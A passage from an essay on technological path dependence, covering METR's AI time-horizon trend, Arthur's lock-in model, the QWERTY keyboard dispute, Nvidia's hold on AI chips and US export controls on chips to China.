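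METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the average human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time of the time horizon at 196 days for models going back to 2019. Progress had already sped up by then. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at about 110 days in November 2026. The time horizon grows between three- and fourfold in a year at the January rate, and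 tenfold at the November rate.

You can run the transistor test on these numbers, but only roughly. In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of about an hour. At one doubling every six and a half months, the best model in November 2026 would have had a time horizon of about 8 hours, but Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours. In natural logarithms, the forecast rise was about 2.1 and the actual rise was 3.3, so the forecast was 1.2 too low. The forecast covers 1.67 years and uses six years of earlier data, so the square root in the formula is about 1.46.

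Whether the miss counts as a trend break depends on *K*. If AI progress were as regular as transistor progress, with a *K* of 0.24, the miss would be about 3.3 spreads, a clear break. But Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, and their fitted line implies a *K* of about 1.0 for something improving this fast. The miss would then be less than one spread, which is unremarkable. Their line describes costs, and nothing in their data improved this fast, so the second figure may well be too high. METR also finds that a steady exponential fits its older results well, which suggests less noise. The doubling time has shortened at each reading since 2024, which would be unexpected if the drift were constant. The acceleration is probably real, but six years is a short record for proving it.

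### What is getting hard to measure

The time horizons are uncertain, especially for the best models. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original chart took people 8 hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time has to be extrapolated beyond the longest task, and small differences in the results change the estimate a lot. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours, a gap of almost four doublings, or about two years of progress at the January rate. By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

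Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because people have to do them first. Timing three experts on each of 40 tasks that take a working week would require 4,800 hours of skilled labour. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite and relied on estimates for the rest. The November update added harder tasks, so its 27-hour figure comes from a different test than the one-hour figure from March 2025. METR has found that the trend can shift with the mix of tasks.

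The chart covers performance on self-contained tasks whose answers software can check. The November update included some tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

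Data from real work give lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its own research tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which these agents succeed half the time is therefore no more than a few hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's figure for the best public models. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that people who extend METR's line greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

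The OpenAI figures still show fast progress. The company's agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than at two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least close to METR's January rate, but the figures can't show whether progress in real work has also sped up to a doubling every 3.6 months.

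### Whether the pace has changed

The strongest evidence of a break in the trend comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff worked there from August to October 2026 and had access to data on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's own index of test scores, the ratio was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The whole interval is well above 1, so chance variation in the scores is unlikely to explain the faster improvement.

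The comparison period is a bigger worry. METR says progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like an acceleration. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't verify the analysis, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, saying it would help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR could do the study only with the company's cooperation, which some critics think weakens it as a check on Anthropic.

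In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived in 2026, with the same drift before and after. But Zvi argues that when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the scores keep climbing more steeply, which one jump can't explain. If so, people who can see only public models will learn of a trend break later than the companies do.

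Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three other measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a programming test in which models work without outside tools. It had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it might have missed a break in the trend. Epoch AI also notes that AI companies have targeted programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. That makes it easy to use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers.

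The AI trend, like Moore's law, partly reflects where companies put their effort. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes companies competing for the best time horizon, and hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and data centres in the hope that the trend will continue. Nobody has shown how much slower progress would be with less money, particularly as the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Different targets might also have produced a different trend, with more progress on work that needs judgement, although companies find such work harder to train for.

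But the source of the effort may be changing. To keep Moore's law going, chipmakers had to hire ever more researchers. METR estimates, very roughly, that 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from using AI to develop AI, mostly as an assistant to researchers. If AI takes over more of that work, the trend will depend less on hiring and more on computing power. METR saw nothing in algorithms, computing power or data that would seriously slow progress over the following 12 months. But it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.

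## Finding what holds a direction in place

The third step is to find out what keeps people with the present technology and what it would take to get them to leave, since a steady trend does not explain why people keep to it. Chipmakers kept up with Moore's law because a company that fell behind would have lost customers, and anyone who wanted a different path would have had to change that incentive.

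### Six causes to look for

Hughes attributed momentum to capital, organisations, skills and habits. Economists divide the causes more finely, which helps because some fade sooner than others.

One cause is learning by use, in which a technology improves because people use it. The economist Brian Arthur, who worked out much of the theory in this field, gives the example of supersonic aircraft in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). These aircraft improved rapidly once real ones had spent time in the air. Learning protects the leading technology only if a rival can't use the same lessons. Experience of building typewriters, for instance, was useful for any keyboard layout. A rival may perform badly because the idea is poor or because few people have worked on it, and it helps to check which. The same question arises with AI chips.

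Scale can hold a direction in place when each unit gets cheaper as output grows. In Arthur's example, road and rail compete for freight, and each becomes cheaper per ton as it carries more. A well-timed lobbying campaign or a new industrial region could tip freight towards one of them, and its falling costs would then attract more. Judging such a lead requires comparing the two at the same scale instead of at today's prices, and finding out whether the savings run out. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it expands because builders use the best dam sites first, so other sources of electricity keep a share of the market.

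With network effects, a technology's value to each user depends on how many others use it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on the economics of the subject, gives the example of track gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway benefits when more of its neighbours use the same gauge, because trains can run through from one line to the next. The strength of a network effect depends on how much a user would lose by switching alone, and whether a converter could make up for the loss.

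Complementary tools and skills are what people need alongside a technology, such as trained operators, spare parts or software. It matters who would bear the burden of replacing them, because one side can often adapt much more easily than the other. By the 1890s, typewriter makers could change a keyboard at little cost, but trained typists could not easily learn a new layout.

Sunk capital is money that an owner has already spent and can't recover. If an old factory makes a part for 6 in running costs, and a new one would make it for 4 plus another 3 for the building, the owner keeps the old factory because 6 is less than 7. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, treat this as ordinary good sense, since the old building costs nothing more to keep. The owner has reason to keep it only until it wears out or the full cost of the new method drops below 6. The age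 of the equipment and the date when its owners must replace it therefore help show how long sunk capital will hold a direction in place.

Expectations hold a technology in place when people choose what they think others will choose. These expectations can form before a product has any advantage, and companies try to create them. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, credited Arthur's ideas for the way the company launched its Java programming language, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. Expectations can change much faster than factories or skills. One way to judge how firm they are is to consider whether a public commitment by one very large buyer would change what the others planned to buy.

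### How a small lead becomes permanent

Arthur's best-known contribution is a model of how increasing returns can lead to lock-in. He first circulated it in 1983 and published a later version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). The numbers below are made up to show how the model works.

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of them would get 2 units more value from A than from B if both had the same number of adopters. The other half prefer B by the same amount. Each past adopter of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value for the next person.

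Let *d* be A's lead, the number of people who have chosen A minus the number who have chosen B. A fan of A gains 2 + 0.1*d* by choosing A over B, and a fan of B gains 0.1*d* − 2. At first everyone chooses their favourite, so each choice is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. But when the lead reaches 21, a fan of B gains 2.1 from A's popularity and loses only 2 by giving up B. From then on everyone picks A, and the lead can only grow. The same happens with B if it gets 21 ahead.

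One of the two technologies is certain to take over eventually, on average after 441 people have chosen. Each starts with an even chance. If one gets 10 users ahead by luck, its chance of winning rises to 74%, although the technologies and people's tastes haven't changed. An observer who knew everything except the order in which people arrived could predict that one technology would win but not which one.

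If popularity made a technology less valuable, as with dams, people would instead move away from whichever technology was ahead, and the market would settle near half and half regardless of the early order.

### What it costs to reverse

Suppose a government wants to switch the market to B after A has taken it. It can't tell who prefers which technology, so it must offer anyone who chooses B a payment large enough to persuade fans of A, which is at least 2 + 0.1*d*, where *d* is A's lead. At a lead of 20, the first person gets 4 units. That person's choice cuts the lead to 19, so the next gets 3.9, and so on until B is 20 ahead and the payment falls to zero. After one more adopter, even fans of A choose B without a payment.

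Adding up the payments gives a total of 0.05 × (*d* + 20) × (*d* + 21).

| A's lead when payments start | First payment | People who must choose B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 20 | 4 | 41 | 82 |
| 50 | 7 | 71 | 248.5 |
| 100 | 12 | 121 | 726 |

The cost grows roughly with the square of the lead, because a larger lead means more people to pay and a larger payment for each. At a lead of 50, drawing B level costs 227.5 and gives it an even chance of winning. Spending another 21 makes its victory certain.

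A small subsidy may have no effect. At a lead of 50, even the fans of B prefer A by 3 units, so nobody would accept 2.5 units to choose B. A fixed offer of 5 units would attract the fans of B but not those of A, so the lead would wander up and down by chance. If it fell below 30, the fans of A would start taking the money too, and B would drive A out. If it rose above 70, nobody would take the money. Arthur says that a government trying to keep a balance between two such technologies is on a razor's edge, and he advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process at the outset.

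In this example, the two technologies are equally good overall because each has the same number of fans. The total therefore measures only what it would take to switch to B. Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how much better B would be.

### What the model leaves out

Arthur simplifies the model with some strong assumptions. People can't wait to see which technology wins. They get the value available when they choose, and later adopters add nothing to it. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers. He shows that the same result holds with more than two technologies, or with unequal numbers of fans, although the lead then tends to drift one way.

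The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that value keeps rising with popularity. If popularity stops adding value after 15 adopters, it can never add more than 1.5. That isn't enough to make anyone give up a favourite worth 2 more, so both technologies survive.

Suppose instead that the value stops rising after 100 adopters, and that A already has more than 100 while B has none. The fans of B now prefer A by 8 units. Paying 81 of them just enough to choose B, with payments falling from 8 units to zero, costs 324 in total. After that they choose B without being paid, and the two technologies share the market. The cost would be the same if a million people had chosen A. If the value kept rising, even a lead of 1,000 would cost about 52,000 to reverse. So it is important to know whether the leader is still gaining from its size or has already gained most of what it can.

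Liebowitz and Margolis object mainly to the assumptions about ownership and foresight. They discuss another of Arthur's examples, in which the first person to choose gets a payoff of 10 from A but only 4 from B. B improves faster and gives a higher payoff once more than 30 people have adopted it, but nobody wants to adopt it first. Everyone chooses A regardless of the order in which they arrive, so the market can settle on a worse technology without any historical accident.

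But if people knew how the payoffs would rise, and each user's payoff rose as others joined, they could all choose B from the start. If early users did not share in the later gains, an owner of B could pay them to go first and charge later users more. In the earlier example, an owner who spent 82 units to overturn a lead of 20 could then charge each new adopter slightly less than B's advantage over A and recover the money from about 40 more people.

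This is a good reason to doubt that large, obvious losses last long in a market. It is weaker when nobody owns the better technology, when its owner can't borrow, or when the owner of A cuts prices in reply. Arthur warns in the abstract of his 1989 paper that lock-in can get worse when people form rational expectations about what others will choose, because they may all expect A to win.

### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

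The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, named after the first six letters on its top row. The economic historian Paul David popularized the example. His *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) starts with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years improving the machine, during which he moved the letters out of alphabetical order to reduce the jams. Remington agreed to make the typewriter in 1873.

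QWERTY's early lead was tiny, with at most about 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Some rival typewriters had no typebars, the metal arms that jammed, and came with a more sensible keyboard whose middle row, DHIATENSOR, had enough letters to write over 70% of English words. But touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and people taught it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. Offices then wanted machines that typists knew, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that offices had. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

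David concluded that the typewriter industry had standardised too early "on the wrong system". He compared it with a keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that the faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard would cover the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

That figure has not held up well. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that Dvorak conducted the Navy study himself in 1944 and stood to earn licence fees from his design. It also describes a 1956 government test of 20 typists, in which those using Dvorak's keyboard were less accurate and the lead researcher found no case for switching federal employees to it.

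*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) is the main challenge to David. It cites three ergonomic studies in which typing was 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster on Dvorak's keyboard than on QWERTY, and concludes that Dvorak's keyboard had no clear advantage. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) replies that a competitor with an edge of even 2% would normally win, so something must have been blocking Dvorak's keyboard.

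Later work also suggests that Dvorak has a small advantage. Comparing keyboards fairly is hard because almost everyone has learned QWERTY. In a 2014 test, H. Cho avoided this problem by giving 15 people scrambled words, which made them press the same keys as a Dvorak typist would, or the equivalent for QWERTY, without being familiar with either pattern. *How bad is QWERTY really?*, a review of this research, reports that 12 of the 15 were faster with the Dvorak pattern, by around 5%.

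Relearning is the obvious obstacle. Studies in the review found that people needed 2 to 24 days to regain their old speed. If they worked at half speed during that time, they would lose 1 to 12 days of work, and a 5% gain would take 20 to 240 working days to make up for it. Retraining could be worthwhile for a full-time typist, but few employers would want to pay for it, since, as David notes, the typist could take the new skill to another company.

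The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether people get stuck on an inferior technology by having volunteers choose repeatedly between two competing platforms, one of them clearly worse. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes their result that in 60 runs, the volunteers never got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a head start. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reproduces their conclusion that theorists worry about this danger far more than real markets justify.

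The experiment is good evidence that people can coordinate when they can see which option is better and can easily change their minds. It is weaker evidence about technologies that people have spent years learning or building factories for. Even if the true chance of getting stuck were 5%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no cases in 60 runs.

Kay also ran a simulation to test whether QWERTY was a bad design. He counted how often two consecutive letters in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of 145,000 words, would have used neighbouring typebars, which were the most likely to jam. This happened 146 times with QWERTY and 5,599 times with an alphabetical keyboard. Galbraith and Kay give a figure of 2,358 for Dvorak's keyboard. Sholes had solved the jamming problem almost as well as anyone could have.

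In 2011 Kay saw QWERTY as strong support for path dependence, because a fix for a temporary mechanical problem had become a lasting standard. Galbraith and Kay now argue that it is not a true case of path dependence, partly because it has survived on computers that let people rearrange the keys. The count doesn't settle the question, because it shows that QWERTY was a good choice in 1873 but not that it is the best layout for a machine without typebars.

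QWERTY's survival on computers is more revealing, because people can now switch without persuading an employer or a typing school to switch as well. Windows, iPhones and Android phones all offer Dvorak's layout, according to the BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?* Most people stay with QWERTY anyway. Whatever kept typists on QWERTY in the 1890s, the main obstacles now are the effort of relearning and the small reward, and neither depends on what other people do.

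### Three degrees of path dependence

People on both sides of this dispute often mean different things by "path dependence." Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of it, based on how much was lost and whether anyone could have avoided the loss.

- First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. If two video formats are equally good, it doesn't matter which one a country happens to adopt.
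- Second-degree path dependence means that the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- Third-degree path dependence means that people knew, or could have found out, that another path was better, and could have taken it at a cost smaller than the gain, but did not.

Only third-degree path dependence involves a mistake that someone could have corrected. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, because anyone who knows of a large avoidable loss can make money by ending it.

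You can turn their scheme into three questions about any technology. Is there a better option? Could people have known that when they made the choice? Would fixing the loss now be worth the effort and expense? A keyboard layout a few per cent better than QWERTY probably exists, but hardly anyone could have known that in the 1890s, when touch typing was new. Switching might be worthwhile for some full-time typists, but for most people the gain is too small. David's ten-day figure would have made QWERTY a third-degree case, but without it QWERTY looks like a minor second-degree one.

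The videotape market did change direction. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette that could record for longer. In 1977 RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in the United States for $1,000, and Zenith cut the price of its Betamax machine to $996. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by mid-1979 the ratio was more than two to one. Reviews found little difference in picture quality. Sony's lead did not protect it once buyers could see an advantage they cared about and the companies behind VHS had an interest in promoting it.

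This case is less helpful for judging a rival that nobody has developed. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have beaten petrol ones if engineers had given them equal attention. Liebowitz and Margolis call such claims impossible to prove or disprove, since nobody can know what unfunded research would have found. They are right about claims that are only about the past, but when a choice is still open, people can fund some of the missing research and see how quickly the neglected option improves.

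Their rule about cost also needs care. They count the expense of getting everyone to agree as part of the cost of switching, so if that expense is greater than the gain, staying put is efficient by definition. But the expense depends on who is acting. A typist who wants a new keyboard has to learn it alone, while the US Navy could order thousands of Dvorak machines, and did before the Treasury blocked the purchase.

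The answer can also change over time. Suppose people discover that B would be worth 150 units more than A to everyone who comes later. In the example above, reversing a lead of 20 costs 82 units, so the switch is worth making. Reversing a lead of 50 costs about 249, so the switch is no longer worth making, even though B is as good as before. Often people learn which technology is better only by using both, and A's lead keeps growing while they do.

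## Testing the claim on computing hardware

Nvidia, which started out making graphics chips for video games, designed most of the chips now used to train and run AI models. Programmers know its software, other companies build tools for it, and each new user gives the rest another reason to stay. AI chips therefore look like a strong case of the lock-in Arthur described, and a good test of whether anyone can still redirect computing.

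### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, made the best-known case for path dependence in computing in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's oldest example is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine of 1837, a machine that in theory could have carried out any calculation. Babbage never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Nobody continued the work after he died in 1871, and engineers rediscovered several of his ideas a century later, when they had electronic parts to build them with.

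The more important example is the neural network, the kind of AI model that now dominates the field. By 1989 researchers had most of the methods that deep networks (those with many layers) depend on. These included backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each number in a network after an error, and which had been invented and then reinvented twice. Yet most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as a promising line of research. Hooker attributes much of the delay to the chips available at the time.

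A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs takes 16 million multiplications. The weights form a grid called a matrix, and the arithmetic is "dense" when nearly every entry is nonzero. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so a chip can do many at once.

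An ordinary processor, or CPU, is poor at this. It has a few fast units that can follow any kind of complicated instruction, and it fetches its data from memory through a narrow channel. A graphics chip, or GPU, has thousands of simple units that do the same operation on different numbers, because a video game must calculate the colours of millions of dots on a screen. With 10,000 units, the 16 million multiplications take 1,600 steps. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores (separate calculating units within a processor) to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, Hooker notes, other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

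Researchers had seen the need for such chips in the 1980s, and some companies built specialised machines. Many of those machines suited Lisp and Prolog, programming languages for the logical rules that most AI researchers then worked with, and were a bad fit for neural networks. They also had too few buyers, and Thinking Machines, which made the best known of them, went bankrupt when its military funding ran out. GPUs survived because gamers bought them.

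Hooker's history supports a weaker conclusion than the word "lottery" suggests. Babbage's ideas and neural networks both eventually succeeded, so in these cases bad luck with hardware only delayed their success. It may not even explain the whole delay, since neural networks also needed large collections of labelled examples, which hardly existed before the internet. But we know about these two ideas only because they later succeeded, and nobody would be writing now about an idea that never had a suitable chip.

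Capsule networks may be an idea of that kind. Researchers proposed them in 2017 to fix weaknesses in object recognition, such as trouble with rotated images. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs, because they use operations other than matrix multiplication. Nobody knows how good they would have become on chips that suited them. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. It pays off only if people use it for more than three years, so chipmakers back methods that already have customers.

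### What CUDA adds

Nvidia strengthened its position with CUDA, the software platform it released in 2007 for programming its GPUs. Programs written directly in CUDA run only on Nvidia's chips. Most AI researchers never write any, because they use a more convenient tool such as PyTorch, which calls on Nvidia's ready-made routines. They may need to change only a few lines of code to move an ordinary model to another company's chip. But if the model contains an unusual operation, somebody has to write and tune a new routine for the other chip.

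Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, measured this problem along with the speed and power use of eight kinds of AI chip, including Nvidia's, AMD's and Google's. The best chip depended on the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of requests handled at once. They name software as a main bottleneck for the newer chips. Compiling a program, which means translating it into a chip's own instructions, took up to 5,000 times as long on them as on a GPU.

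How much this matters depends on how much the buyer spends on chips. In an invented example, moving to a rival chip takes 50 engineers one year, at $500,000 each, and the rival does the same work for 20% less. The move costs $25 million, so it pays for itself within a year only if the company spends at least $125 million a year on chips. A university laboratory that spends $200,000 a year would save $40,000 a year, far too little to justify the move.

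Research papers mostly mention Nvidia's chips, as you would expect from such laboratories. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often papers mention each kind of AI chip, and projects the total for 2026 from the papers published by 1 June. Nvidia accounts for 44,715 of the 49,339 mentions, or about 91%. The total grew by 10.7% in a year and Nvidia's mentions by 10.9%, so its rivals gained no share overall. Mentions of AMD, the other large maker of GPUs, nearly doubled, but only from 251 to 472. Groq, the start-up whose chips came up most often, had 264, and Nvidia had already bought it.

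### Computing has turned before

An earlier direction in the chip industry looked just as fixed. For decades companies made processors faster by raising their clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, so software sped up without programmers having to rewrite it. Around 2005 chipmakers stopped relying on this and began putting several cores on each chip.

Chipmakers switched to multicore processors because their chips were getting too hot. Near the top of a processor's speed range, extra speed needs extra voltage, and power use rises with roughly the cube of the speed. A core running at 80% of full speed therefore uses about half the power (0.8³ is 0.51). Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and can do 1.6 times the work, as long as programmers can split the work between them.

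At about the same time, Intel and Hewlett-Packard tried to redirect the industry and failed. Their new design, sold as Itanium, relied on software to decide in advance which instructions a chip could carry out together. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, attributes its failure to software that was not mature enough for this task, promises of speed that the chips did not meet, and a new instruction set that disrupted the existing stock of programs for Intel's older x86 chips. Multicore chips, which succeeded, could still run those programs, so people did not have to replace their software.

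These cases are some evidence that computing can change course, but weaker than they seem. Physics forced the move to many cores, and the move to GPUs was closer to an accident. Google's decision to design its own AI chip, which it put to work in 2015, is better evidence that people can choose to change course. The Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, does little except multiply and add matrices. Yazdanbakhsh reports that on neural networks it did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as other processors of the time.

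By the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than any other company, and Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to TPUs. The estimate converts every chip into "H100-equivalents", named after a 2022 Nvidia chip, by comparing peak speeds. This is only a rough guide, because chips also differ in memory and software quality. Google's use of TPUs is still growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

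Google still buys from Nvidia, however. Epoch AI estimates that Google provided about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. One analyst says that Google can't get enough TPUs and has to fill the gap with Nvidia chips. Google also rents computers to other companies, most of which want Nvidia chips. So even a company that doesn't need CUDA itself has to offer it to customers who depend on it.

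### Why the paper counts and the contracts differ

Nvidia's share is much smaller in contracts than in papers. By July 2026, according to Air Street Press, OpenAI had disclosed deals for 26 gigawatts of computing capacity, made up of 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 of AMD chips and 10 of a custom chip that Broadcom is making. Anthropic had disclosed 6 gigawatts, only one of them from Nvidia. Nvidia has 91% of the mentions in papers but 38% of OpenAI's disclosed capacity and 17% of Anthropic's.

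The paper count and the contracts reflect different users. A paper by a student with one GPU adds as much to the count as a paper by a team with 10,000, so the count mostly reflects what many small users have. A handful of very large buyers sign the contracts, and they are the ones who save much more than they spend on new software. They also publish less of their best work than they used to. Researchers who use a model through a cloud service often don't name the chip, which is probably partly why mentions of TPUs fell by 7% in a year when Google was deploying them at a record rate.

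The measures also cover different periods. The chip that papers mention most is the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and mentions of its 2022 successors have only now doubled. Contracts cover chips for the next several years, and most of OpenAI's non-Nvidia capacity does not exist yet. The Broadcom chip had not shipped in volume by July. Buyers can cancel or shrink such deals, and a credible alternative can also help a company get a better price from Nvidia. Gigawatts measure electrical power, and a less efficient chip does less computing per gigawatt.

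The contracts are the better guide to whether Nvidia's lead can shrink, and the papers to how few of its users could leave today.

### Changing the vendor and changing the arithmetic

OpenAI could replace every Nvidia chip it uses and still do the same kind of calculation, because AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Broadcom's custom chip are all built to multiply dense matrices quickly. Competition between these chips doesn't help a researcher working on capsule networks, which run as badly on TPUs as on GPUs. The choice of arithmetic is separate from the choice of vendor and looks much harder to change.

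*Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same arithmetic persists. It compares the history of image-generating models with the history of chips and finds that chip designers adapted to each kind of model only after it had succeeded. Nvidia's 2022 chips, for example, included circuits for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. This finding and Hooker's seemingly opposite claim can both be true, because researchers pick models that run well on the chips they have, and designers tune the next chips to those models. A new kind of model would have to wait for suitable chips, and those chips would have to wait for the model to succeed.

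Several unusual chips help show which layer is stuck. Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips. The first version, in 2019, had 400,000 cores and 18 gigabytes of memory on the chip, so data had less far to travel. Golden and colleagues calculate that the current version would need about half the power of Nvidia's H100s for the same peak speed. The chip's form is radically different, but customers use it for the same matrix arithmetic.

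Photonic chips, which calculate with light instead of electric current, would be an even bigger change in manufacturing, but most designs for AI also multiply matrices. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, judge that photonic chips are not ready for the largest models.

Neuromorphic chips are the best test because they replace the arithmetic. They imitate nerve cells, which stay quiet until enough signals reach them, so each part of the chip works only when signals arrive. IBM's TrueNorth (2014) had a million artificial neurons and ran on 70 milliwatts, far less than a light bulb. Intel has since linked 1,152 of its own neuromorphic chips into a system with 1.15 billion neurons. But Patel and Singh judge these chips not ready for the largest models either, and IBM's later NorthPole chip runs ordinary neural networks.

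Neuromorphic computing may be worse for the tasks people care about, or it may suffer from the hardware lottery, since researchers have spent far more effort on models that suit GPUs than on models that suit chips like TrueNorth. The second explanation would gain support if somebody designed a good language model for neuromorphic chips and it improved quickly with modest funding. The evidence so far does not show which explanation is right. Patel and Singh point out that when a model writes an answer, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, a problem that could eventually shift the advantage toward other hardware. The remedy they find most promising is to do some of the calculation inside the memory, but models would still rely on matrix calculations.

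Tesla's Dojo shows that some buyers find it hard even to change vendors. Tesla announced the system in 2021, with a chip of its own design, to train the software that drives its cars. In August 2025 it disbanded the team. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said it made no sense to split the company's effort between two quite different chip designs. In January 2026 he said that work on a later version would restart, for computers in space. By Air Street Press's count, Tesla had meanwhile built a cluster equivalent to roughly 66,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Dojo had one main use, whereas Google could spread the cost of TPUs over search, translation, image processing and cloud customers.

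### Export controls as a forced switch

It is usually hard to tell whether Nvidia's customers can't leave or don't want to. The United States has run something like an experiment on this question since 7 October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, tightened the restrictions a year later, partly through *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

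For four years the experiment was leaky, because Chinese companies could not buy the best Nvidia chips but could rent time on them in other countries. The bureau itself had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. Nobody knows how much capacity Chinese companies rented, but the post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million in the world.

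Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers also brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low figure rests on indictments and press investigations and equals about a quarter of what China bought legally or made at home. The median would add more than half to that legal supply, and the high figure would mean that smugglers brought in most of China's AI computing power.

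To restrict renting, the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Exporters now also need licences to send such chips to the four South-East Asian countries and Brazil. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so the rule has not yet had its full effect.

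### What happened to Huawei's chips

Chinese companies did move to Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend line. According to figures from the research firm IDC, reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and had 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had 28%. These figures imply that Nvidia's share was a little under two thirds a year earlier.

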